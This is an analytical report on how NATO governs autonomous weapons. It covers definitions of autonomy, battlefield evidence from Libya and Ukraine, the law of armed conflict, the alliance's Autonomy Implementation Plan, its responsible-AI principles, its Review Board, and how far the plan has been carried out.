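# Military Autonomy in Alliances: NATO's Implementation Plan, Human Control and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons

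## What is an autonomous weapon, and what must an alliance settle about it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to apply force to it, usually by firing. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and even a landmine fits the definition. Engineers can now build such weapons for a wider range of targets and places. The armed forces that want them include those of NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, a defensive alliance of 32 European and North American states. In October 2022 NATO adopted an Autonomy Implementation Plan for bringing autonomous systems into service. NATO's members want equipment that works together, which they call interoperability, but each keeps its own rules on when a machine may use force.

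### Autonomy belongs to functions

An armed drone on a mission has to navigate, search an area, tell objects apart, choose a target and strike it. Engineers can automate any of these tasks and leave the rest to a person, so autonomy describes individual functions better than whole machines. A drone that flies itself home when it loses its radio signal is autonomous in navigation but may still need a human command for every shot. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, Ukrainian firms develop standalone software for perception, target recognition, navigation and the final approach that fits many kinds of drone. A drone can therefore gain an autonomous function through a software update, without any visible change.

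Specialists use the term "loop" to describe a person's role in a weapon's decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has chosen or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, matches the first arrangement roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

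The match is only rough because a weapon's place on this scale can change with how its owners use it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can carry out a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

### Two definitions and three weapons

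American policy, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon about the risks of haste for American and allied troops.

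The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. The system compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence, so the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the American directive leaves them out of its scope.

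A ship's close-in defence gun is clearly an autonomous weapon under both definitions. Radar tracks an incoming missile and the gun fires when the missile meets preset criteria, since a sailor would be too slow to approve each burst. The US directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised systems, such as this gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects.

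Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area and then destroy themselves by diving on a target. Whether they are autonomous depends on the model. Israel's Harpy has hunted radar transmitters by their emissions since the early 1990s. It selects its target from a class of objects, which makes it autonomous on either definition, though Just Security calls it only "arguably" autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. An operator flew the munition, chose the target and gave up control only for the final dive. The Altius is harder to classify. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous one depends on what its owners intend it to do, so a drone that could choose its own targets but whose owners do not let it seems to meet both. The ICRC includes weapons that merely have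 an autonomous mode, which suggests counting such a drone as autonomous.

Some drones can stay locked on a target after the enemy jams their radio link. The pilot steers by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. If the connection is lost, software keeps tracking the vehicle in the video image and flies the drone into it. Nobody is in contact with the drone at the moment of impact, but it is not autonomous under either definition, because a person selected the target. The Pentagon lists terminal guidance, meaning automatic steering on the last stretch, among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, and the ICRC excludes mere "locking on" to a pre-defined target.

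The answer changes if the vehicle disappears under trees and the software searches for a similar one. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive, now superseded, said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications must not select targets that no authorised person had previously selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but its definitions lead to the same result.

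A case from Just Security is harder to classify. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones search the area for them one by one. The directive does not make clear whether each tank still belongs to the group that the commander selected, so the strike could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

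Some allies have drawn the line elsewhere. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) recounts that British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. This high threshold allowed Britain to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Its 2022 doctrine softened the definition. Such differences matter for an alliance because two members could own the same gun, and one could call it autonomous while the other truthfully denied having any autonomous weapons.

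Lundgren and Wood also criticize the broad American and ICRC definition. It covers missile interceptors and mines, and read literally it might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. They would keep it as a base and add qualifiers, such as the kind of target and the setting. That seems right, since the label "autonomous" settles very little about a weapon and works best as a starting point for discussing it.

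NATO's own definition is fairly demanding. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, it describes an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach set goals within defined parameters, based on acquired knowledge and a changing understanding of its situation, and follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The definition covers any machine, armed or not, but a close-in gun running on fixed criteria would hardly qualify. Describing a weapon as "unpredictable" also raises legal concerns, which are discussed below.

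### What machines have done in battle

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive. According to the ICRC, forces usually use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armed forces buy loitering munitions for attack and work on swarms.

The most famous claim of something beyond this comes from Libya. In 2021 a report to the United Nations Security Council described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a strike drone made by the Turkish firm STM, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly needed no data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that this was a fully autonomous weapon used against people. STM disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The lack of a data link proves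 little by itself, because a drone without one may be choosing its own target or homing on one that a pilot has already marked. The public record does not show which happened in Libya.

Ukraine offers far better evidence, most of it about terminal guidance. Breaking Defense (2025), citing research by the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar, reported that of the nearly two million drones Kyiv contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000, or roughly half of one per cent, definitely used AI guidance. On those drones, the software took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. An operator had to steer the rest until impact, and jamming could bring them down.

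According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, AI targeting reached small short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, names several Ukrainian models that fly more than 100 kilometres behind the front and then lock on to their targets automatically. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace by mid-2026. The people who build these systems make modest claims. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called the present state "task-level autonomy".

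Operation Spiderweb shows that a highly automated weapon can still leave the choice of target to a person. In June 2025 Ukraine flew small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, but operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Under the American definitions, that makes the attack semi-autonomous.

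The evidence is weaker for weapons that choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and strike targets with no operator. This is an enemy's assessment of what the weapon can do, and is weaker evidence of how it has been used. In August 2026 Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a report that fully autonomous drones had killed people in Ukraine in a test. The article treats the report as unverified and contrasts it with Ukraine's position that people must keep their role in the use of force and that AI may not act in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, the rule on interception is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance on so many Ukrainian drones. As of late 2026, it is common for software to finish a strike on a target chosen by a person, but its use to pick the target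 in an attack is plausible and reported, not established.

### The law that every weapon must meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its duties fall on people, and a commander cannot transfer them to a machine. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. States disagree about when an attack begins, but it is hard to see who else could make that judgment after activation.

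Distinction is the rule that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Some things, such as warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature and will still be so an hour after a weapon is launched. Others change status with their use. A requisitioned truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front but probably not afterwards, and a similar truck may be carrying fleeing families. A person's status can change in seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it to a sensor. The ICRC therefore proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. States disagree about how much of this existing law already requires.

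Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the weapon strikes, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. There is also a long-standing dispute over how much military advantage to count. Several NATO members, among them the United States, Britain, France and Germany, count the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of each part. The ICRC accepts this for a set of loitering munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system, but insists that the "whole" be a finite event. Otherwise the user of a weapon left active for days could justify any single strike by the value of the campaign.

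Precautions are the practical steps that protect civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will do least harm, giving warning where possible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Each is a duty to do what is feasible. The last is hard to meet with the drones that have done so well in Ukraine, because an operator may be unable to call back a drone that no longer needs a radio link. The ICRC argues that the limits of the weapon a force chose do not excuse it. If the force could feasibly have used a weapon that allowed a person to intervene, the law may require it to do so.

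Legal review comes before any of this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer has to be able to predict how the weapon will behave, so the ICRC regards a system whose effects nobody can understand or foresee as unlawful in itself. It also holds that a software change that alters how the weapon selects targets requires a new review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own directive. Each state conducts its own review, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result or to accept the conclusion of an ally that tested the same weapon.

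### Why an alliance is not a large state

A state can write a rule for its autonomous weapons and order its forces to obey it, but NATO cannot. Its governing body, the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes only if no member objects, and any member can hold out for weaker wording. This makes it much easier for members to agree on a general principle than on what an operator must be able to see and do before a weapon fires.

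The alliance also has little of its own to regulate. NATO as an organisation owns some radar aircraft and a few large surveillance drones, all unarmed. The ships, guns and loitering munitions belong to the members, which buy them, review them and train the people who use them. Even under the treaty's promise of mutual defence, each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary". When members lend forces to a NATO operation, they give its commander authority for agreed tasks but keep full command themselves. They may also attach national caveats, which are limits on what their troops may do. In Afghanistan, some caveats kept contingents out of the more dangerous provinces, and commanders had to plan around these limits.

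Autonomous systems make this old arrangement harder to sustain, because part of their value comes from being connected to one another. Soon after NATO adopted its plan, CEPA argued in an article that allies were aligning their work on autonomy too slowly and that drones can operate as a networked group only if they run compatible software. The head of Auterion, a company that sells drone software, co-wrote the article, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but the technical point is sound. When software lets one ally's drone pass a target to another ally's weapon, two sets of national rules apply to the same operation.

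Suppose one ally's drones find a column of vehicles, a second ally's loitering munitions are already in the air, and an officer from a third commands the operation. The allies have to settle how far a person must understand and influence each strike to have control over it, and whether all three governments expect the same. They must also agree on who has the authority to use force and which country's conditions apply. If the munitions hit a convoy of refugees, is the officer who gave the order responsible, or the state that launched the weapon, the state whose drones misread the column, or several of them?

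## What does NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan say?

NATO has never published its Autonomy Implementation Plan. On 13 October 2022, the day defence ministers approved the plan, NATO (2022) released a summary of roughly 650 words, which answers few of these questions. The summary lists seven desired outcomes, applies the allies' six principles for artificial intelligence, adopted a year earlier, to autonomous systems, and deals only briefly with lethal autonomous weapons.

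### How the plan came about

New technology was a minor subject for NATO's political leaders until the late 2010s. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), two researchers at ETH Zurich, point out in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* that the alliance's 2010 strategic concept, a statement of its overall aims, mentioned the subject only once, in passing. In December 2019 allied leaders agreed on a road map for seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic technologies and space. NATO's Science and Technology Organization had no part in drafting it. Herzog and Kunertova think the lack of expertise shows in the list, which includes things that are not technologies, such as autonomy. The distinction matters because engineers can give autonomy to many kinds of machine, so a single plan for it has to suit a supply truck, a mine-hunting robot and a loitering munition.

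In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed a general strategy, "Foster and Protect". According to NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, it aims to foster technologies with both civilian and military uses and to protect the allies against hostile uses of them. NATO then began to write a separate strategy or plan for each technology. An early one was the AI strategy, which ministers agreed on in October 2021. It contains the six principles, and NATO (2021) released a summary of it too.

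NATO approved the autonomy plan quickly. In September 2022 David van Weel, the NATO official in charge of emerging security challenges, told reporters that negotiations with the allies would start the following week. DefenseScoop's *NATO about to develop new strategy* quotes him as expecting the text to follow "a lot of the lines" of the AI strategy. By mid-October, NATO had announced that ministers had approved the plan. Even if officials had a draft ready, a few weeks was very little time for the thirty governments then in NATO to settle any serious disagreements.

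Van Weel had also promised "common standards that we expect all the allies to adhere to", according to Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022). The public summary contains no such standards but lists adopting them as a goal.

### Seven outcomes and what they would take

NATO worded the outcomes as descriptions of a future in which the work is done, and the summary includes almost nothing about how to do it.

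In that future, the allies share an "understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems. They would need a common vocabulary, so that two navies with the same close-in gun describe it the same way, but specialists do not have one yet. CEPA treats mines and traditional homing missiles as merely automatic because their behaviour is predictable, whereas the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, notes that there is no universally accepted benchmark for a fully autonomous weapon. "Characterisation" may be a wise choice of word, because allies could record which functions a system performs alone, against what targets and for how long, without agreeing on which systems to call autonomous.

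They can also deploy interoperable "systems of systems", meaning networks of different machines, and manage different levels of autonomy. One navy's underwater drone might find a mine and another's robot boat destroy it, which requires common message formats and compatible radio links. Managing levels of autonomy also requires an officer who takes over an ally's drone to know which decisions the software is making alone and how to change the setting, and the two countries' systems may not offer the same settings.

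Another outcome is for the allies and NATO to adopt frameworks, policies, standards and doctrine for autonomous systems "over the longer term", which is the closest the summary comes to a deadline. A standard might fix the format in which a drone reports its position, while doctrine might set out how commanders should use the drone. NATO has long written such texts, and Herzog and Kunertova mention new standardisation agreements on aerial and ground robots.

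Allied forces and NATO's commands are also to hold regular exercises and experiments with autonomous systems. These require test ranges, airspace, safety clearances and some of units' training time. Outsiders can check this outcome more easily than most, because large exercises are hard to hide. Its stated purpose is to drive deployment "at scale", and the wording does not mention experiments that lead the allies to decide against deploying a system.

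The outcome on security calls for measures against "novel threats". Threats listed in the summary include interference with allied systems, attacks by hostile systems, and the loss of technology to rivals. Allies would need navigation that survives jamming, tamper-proof software, defences against drones, and export controls. The summary also warns that adversaries may use disinformation to turn the public against military autonomy.

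The plan's next outcome is "clear pathways" for bringing AI-enabled autonomous systems into service in accordance with the six principles and international law. With such a pathway, a procurement officer would know which tests to run, when lawyers review the weapon and who gives final approval. This outcome covers only systems that use AI, so it excludes mines and guns that fire on fixed criteria.

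Finally, the plan aims for public audiences to trust the alliance to use autonomous systems responsibly. Governments cannot decree this trust, but they could publish how they test such weapons and what went wrong when one failed. Van Weel argued that secrecy would win little trust. NATO also had technology companies in mind. In the month NATO adopted the plan, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products, and Herzog and Kunertova report that the pledge made NATO officials think about their reputation among such firms. The summary also covers trust in the technology and trust during operations, and sets "appropriate levels" of trust as the goal. This qualification is useful because an operator can trust target-recognition software too much.

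### Six principles written for all of AI

The plan's ethical content comes almost entirely from the 2021 AI strategy. NATO's published summary describes each of the strategy's six Principles of Responsible Use in a sentence or two. The table paraphrases them and adds an invented example for each.

| Principle | What allies committed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply | Lawyers review a loitering munition before an army buys it, and commanders launch it only where its sensors can tell military trucks from civilian ones |
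| Responsibility and accountability | Apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | The record of a swarm attack names the officer who set its area, duration and targets |
| Explainability and traceability | Keep AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for reviewing it | After a drone hits a bus, investigators can recover the camera images and the software version |
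| Reliability | Define what the system is for, and test it for those uses throughout its life | An army retests software that learned to recognise tanks from summer images before using it in snow |
| Governability | Keep to intended functions, allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and be able to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off | A robot patrol boat starts following fishing vessels, and its operator notices and stops it |
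| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in software and data | Developers check that software trained on pictures of fighters does not flag every young man in rural dress |

Three of the six principles depend on "appropriate" or "appropriately", which the strategy's summary does not define. The principle on responsibility resembles the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but differs slightly because it applies the word "human" to responsibility instead of judgment. Somebody must answer for what the system does, but the principle does not require that person to make any particular decision.

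The governability principle requires that operators be able to take steps such as deactivation when a system shows "unintended behaviour", which leaves a gap for weapons. Suppose a munition works as its designers intended and is diving on a truck that soldiers have just handed over to refugees. The law of armed conflict requires the attacker to call off the strike if feasible, and the lawfulness principle includes that duty. Read literally, the governability principle does not include it, because the software has done nothing unintended. Operators also cannot switch off a drone by radio when an enemy is jamming the link, so designers would have to build in a limit beforehand, such as a timer or a boundary beyond which the drone cannot attack.

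Much of the vagueness comes from the scope of the principles, which apply to every military use of AI. In an article that NATO (2020) published while developing its AI policy, the deputy head of its innovation unit distinguished between AI for office tasks such as personnel management, AI for supporting missions, and AI for operations, where failures can kill. He suggested that these distinctions might help in writing principles suited to each level of risk. The allies instead adopted one set for everything from payroll software to armed drones, so the wording has to be general enough to cover both.

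The same article explains well how general principles could become useful. Governability implies a technical requirement, such as the ability to disengage, and designing and testing for it should lead to more detailed principles. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues more bluntly that such principles matter only insofar as engineers build them into systems. NATO's ministers gave that job to a new Review Board, which they set up together with the plan.

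The principles "do not affect or supersede" the allies' existing national and international obligations. Explainability checks and reliability certification may take place at "a NATO and/or national level". An ally may therefore assess its own weapon, using its own procedure, and declare that it meets the common baseline.

### What the 2024 revision added

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024 that repeats the six principles unchanged. Finland and Sweden had joined NATO since the autonomy plan, so all 32 current members have now endorsed a text containing the principles. NATO (2024) presented the revision largely as a response to recent advances such as generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The strategy also listed AI-enabled disinformation and gender-based violence as concerns for the first time.

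The revision's provisions on testing matter more for autonomous systems. NATO's summary calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, built on test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. Allied laboratories should be able to determine whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles. A laboratory in one country could then test a drone's target recognition, and buyers in another could use the results, although the text does not require them to.

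The revision also calls for "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which members agree on the capabilities each will provide. This is firmer than anything in the autonomy summary, but it is a commitment to adopt AI and puts no new limit on how an ally uses it. The revised summary lists accountability in teams of people and machines among the issues that merit NATO's attention, but does not mention autonomous weapons.

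### The passage on lethal weapons

On lethal autonomous weapons, the plan relies on the United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are annexed to the *Final report* (2019) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. Under the plan, NATO "will also align" with these principles.

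That commitment is weak. It names only NATO, which owns no armed systems itself, whereas the rest of the summary usually refers to "Allies and NATO". This may just be loose drafting, since 28 of the 30 allies of 2022 had taken part in the meeting that endorsed the principles. "Align" is also vaguer than "comply".

The guiding principles were hardly a standard to comply with, since the parties adopted them to guide further talks, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Richard Moyes stressed this in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. He also noted that France and Germany had already presented the same text as a "political declaration", which let them argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised. NATO did something similar when it made a text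 meant to steer negotiations part of its own policy.

The summary restates two of the eleven principles. One is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems. Moyes thought this added nothing, because no state in the talks had argued the opposite. The other is that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the issue. The summary omits the principles on human responsibility for the use of weapons and on human-machine interaction, which bear more directly on what an operator must do.

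As Article 36 pointed out at the time, the parties wrote "an appropriate framework", not "the". An ally that would rather negotiate elsewhere can therefore accept the sentence. So can an ally that wants no binding rules, because the CCW talks work by consensus and any party can block a result. The summary's next paragraph slightly favours the CCW, since NATO undertakes there to apply its principles alongside guidelines "agreed or to be agreed" in the CCW. The summary includes no similar commitment for rules that states might agree in another forum.

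### What the public text leaves out

The summary does not require any level of human control over a weapon. The word "human" does not appear in it, except as part of "humanitarian". The summary covers the human role only by reference to the six principles, which include "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction".

The text of the Autonomy Implementation Plan sets no threshold for the use of force. It does not specify how reliably software must recognise a tank before a weapon may fire, whether a machine may select people as targets, or how long a weapon may search on its own. It also contains no budget, no deadlines and no duty to report progress. NATO did publish some deadlines in its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, which gives allies 24 months to adopt new technological products, including about 12 months for testing and integration and about 3 for market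 research.

There is also no rule for two allies who share a system but disagree about whether it may fire. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) regards this as the main gap in NATO's work on autonomy. In his view, NATO has standardised machines without settling the authority to use them.

Some of this may be in the unpublished plan. Implementation plans normally include a timetable and name the bodies responsible, so their absence from a short summary is weak evidence that the plan lacks them. It is much less likely that the allies secretly agreed on how much control a person must have, since they take different positions on this in public. NATO's science organisation released a study of the subject in January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the study found broad consensus that "meaningful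 human control" is necessary. That consensus does not settle how much control a person must have.

### Who makes the allies comply

Each ally mostly polices itself. Herzog and Kunertova interviewed senior NATO officials in Brussels in March 2023, five months after the plan's adoption, and closely read the alliance's technology documents. They conclude that NATO has "neither the capacity nor mandate" to monitor how members adopt technology or to enforce its standards. They write that its AI policy depends entirely on what national authorities do with it. They count the autonomy plan among four informal codes that NATO had published by April 2024, with the others covering AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology.

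The study cites eight officials, all anonymous and all from NATO's side, so it is good evidence about what headquarters can do but much weaker evidence about how conscientiously defence ministries follow the principles. The central finding hardly depends on the interviews, because an organisation that decides by consensus and leaves decisions about weapons to its members could not easily punish one of them for buying a badly tested drone.

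Herzog and Kunertova see one incentive to follow NATO's rules, which applies to governments and companies that hope the alliance will support their projects. They also see a risk in publishing rules that NATO cannot enforce. If some members ignore the alliance's professed values, the whole organisation loses credibility, and Russia and China are unlikely to accept similar limits.

### Is a text of principles worth having?

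The best argument for such a text is that the allies could agree on it. Thirty governments with different laws, and in some cases different definitions of autonomy, approved the plan within weeks. A stricter text would have needed the consent of the least willing member, and might have produced a lower common standard than some allies already set for themselves. Under the plan, allies with demanding national rules keep them. The principles also give engineers and buyers in 32 countries the same questions to ask, such as whether a system keeps usable records and whether anyone has tested it for the conditions in which it will operate.

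The charge that the plan settles nothing hard is still correct about the use of force. In the earlier example, three allies separately supply the drones, munitions and commander for an operation against a column of vehicles. Under the principles, they should have tested the software, kept records and made clear who is responsible, which would help if something went wrong. But one ally might require an officer to approve each vehicle as a target, while another lets its munitions search the area and select targets themselves. Both could truthfully call their human-machine interaction "appropriate", and the commander could not tell from the public text which practice to follow.

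## How much of the plan has NATO carried out?

By December 2026 NATO had done a good deal to help its members buy, try out and connect uncrewed systems, but much less, at least in public, to check them. Outsiders cannot measure this directly against the plan because NATO has published no progress report on it. NATO's web page on innovation, updated on 30 November 2026, includes a long timeline of milestones, but its only entry for the Autonomy Implementation Plan is the plan's adoption in October 2022. The page's account of current strategies covers AI, quantum technologies and communication networks, but not autonomy.

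The best available comparison is between the seven outcomes in the plan's summary and what NATO has done since, though much of that was done for reasons other than the plan. Allies are spending heavily on drone defences because of the war in Ukraine and drone incursions into their airspace, and would probably have done so without the plan.

### The Review Board

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for making the six principles usable for engineers and project managers. Under NATO's published terms, each member country nominates one person. Nominees may come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and their expertise may be in law or philosophy as well as computer science.

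The Board writes "toolkits", which include standards and guides to good practice, and helps NATO's own bodies to apply them. It is also a forum where allies exchange experience. The published terms do not give it the power to examine weapons and reject them, although its name suggests that it has this power.

The main check on NATO's own AI projects is self-assessment, in which the people who run a project "periodically" assess how well it follows the principles. A team building software to find ships in satellite images might record which images it used for training, who answers for mistakes and how an analyst can correct the results. This takes few resources and helps conscientious teams notice what they have forgotten. Its weakness is that people who want a project to succeed are assessing their own work, and the terms do not provide for an outside check.

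Allies "may choose" to use the same toolkits in their national programmes. The allies own the weapons, so the Board's work affects a weapon only if the government that owns it adopts that work.

The terms also require the Board to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is sensible, because a questionnaire too long for anyone to complete honestly does not make weapons safer. But the terms do not define which barriers are necessary, and a Board that relies on persuasion will find it hard to defend a demanding test to a ministry that wants to adopt a system quickly.

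### The certification standard

The Board's first task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. It first met on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard was "due to be completed by the end of 2023". The standard was supposed to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability, and to help companies and public institutions.

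There is no public record of a finished standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists the alliance's policy milestones by year but does not include the standard. The slides date from May 2024, five months after the deadline. Two months after the slides, NATO's revised AI strategy still described "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certifying AI as something to develop. The timeline on NATO's innovation page records that work on the standard began in February 2023 but has no entry for its completion, although it includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal. The same page describes the Board as the focal point of NATO's work on responsible AI, so the Board still exists.

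NATO's offices were to be the standard's main users, so they may have an internal version that has not been announced. But NATO also wanted the standard to build public trust and guide companies, and an unpublished document can do little toward either goal.

Even a finished standard would have had limits, because the Board's terms call for a "process standard", which covers how people develop and test a system. A product standard might require that target-recognition software mistake a bus for a military truck no more than once in 10,000 cases under stated conditions. A process standard would require the developer to state the conditions, run the test and keep the result. Two drones could therefore receive the same certificate even though one made ten times as many mistakes as the other.

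In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, told a conference that allies need "agreed standards for how models are trained and documented". Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports his example of two countries that each train an AI model on their own satellite images, labelled according to their own conventions. Their reports contradict each other, and the commander who receives both has no agreed basis for choosing between them. Lynch was speaking about intelligence, not weapons, but when one ally's drone passes a target to another ally's munition, the second ally has the same problem and less time to solve it. Lynch thinks the next three years will decide whether allies apply the rigour of their older military standards to AI before the technology outpaces them.

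The principles have had some influence even without a certificate. NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) names them as guidance for the fund, through which 24 allies invest €1 billion in start-ups. An investor can ask a start-up good questions about testing and accountability before its product reaches any army. The answers matter to the investment decision but do not certify the product for a military buyer.

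### NATO's own targeting software

The Board's influence is greatest over what NATO itself buys, and in 2025 NATO bought software that can affect the use of force. On 14 April, its Communications and Information Agency announced the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO, an "AI-enabled warfighting system", in a statement that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* lists among its references. The American company Palantir makes the system for the alliance's operational command. The software combines data from many sources and helps staff officers with intelligence, planning and targeting. NATO said it completed the purchase about six months after stating the requirement, which is very fast for a military system.

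Maven can influence what a commander believes about a target, although it is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything. If software in a shared headquarters labels a bus depot as a military vehicle park, the mistake can reach every ally whose forces act on that headquarters' information. The person who approves a strike may be relying on the same wrong label.

This makes Maven a good test of the Board's arrangements. Under the Board's terms, the people in charge of such a project should periodically assess it against the principles, and NATO's bodies must comply with the certification standard "once issued". It is not publicly known whether anyone completed an assessment before officers began to use Maven. If NATO never issued the standard, its bodies do not yet have to comply with one.

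### Twenty-four months from need to use

Allied leaders gave speed much more political support. At their summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025, they endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025). The plan sets a 24-month period that starts when an ally identifies a need. Market research takes 3 months and testing and integration take 12, which leaves around 9 for budgets, contracts and delivery. The plan is inconsistent about whether forces should have finished integrating the product by the end of that period or only started.

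None of these deadlines is strict. The plan qualifies each with "in general", and a footnote allows the time to vary with the maturity and nature of the product. Allies are responsible for carrying out the plan.

The plan also calls for allies to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" and to "fail fast". An acquisition risk is the risk of buying something that turns out to be useless, not the risk that a weapon hits the wrong people. The plan keeps the requirement to follow international law and the Principles of Responsible Use, so it formally relaxes no safety rule. But safety checks, such as a legal review or a second round of trials after a poor result, are also procedures that take time, and the plan does not specify which procedures an ally may shorten.

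A year may be enough time to test whether a drone can fly home after losing its radio signal, but it may not be enough for target-recognition software, which can fail on a muddy vehicle or a kind of truck that its developers never photographed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that many of the risks of military AI, including poor performance in new conditions and vulnerability to deliberate deception, stem from insufficient validation. Twelve months of testing and integration might include only one winter at one test range, with no opponent seriously trying to fool the sensors.

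Target-recognition software also changes after testing, because developers usually retrain it on new data and send forces an updated version. The update may fix one error and introduce another, so the old test results no longer fully describe the weapon. A system that kept learning during use would be even harder to certify, because the version in the field could differ from every tested version, and two drones from the same delivery could gradually begin to behave differently.

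Under its reliability principle, NATO committed in 2021 to testing AI systems throughout their life cycle. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a white paper from a NATO-accredited centre for air power in Germany, likewise calls for "recurrent calibrations" of the algorithms in autonomous aircraft. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* recommends that a standing body maintain international validation protocols and update them as new behaviours and failures emerge.

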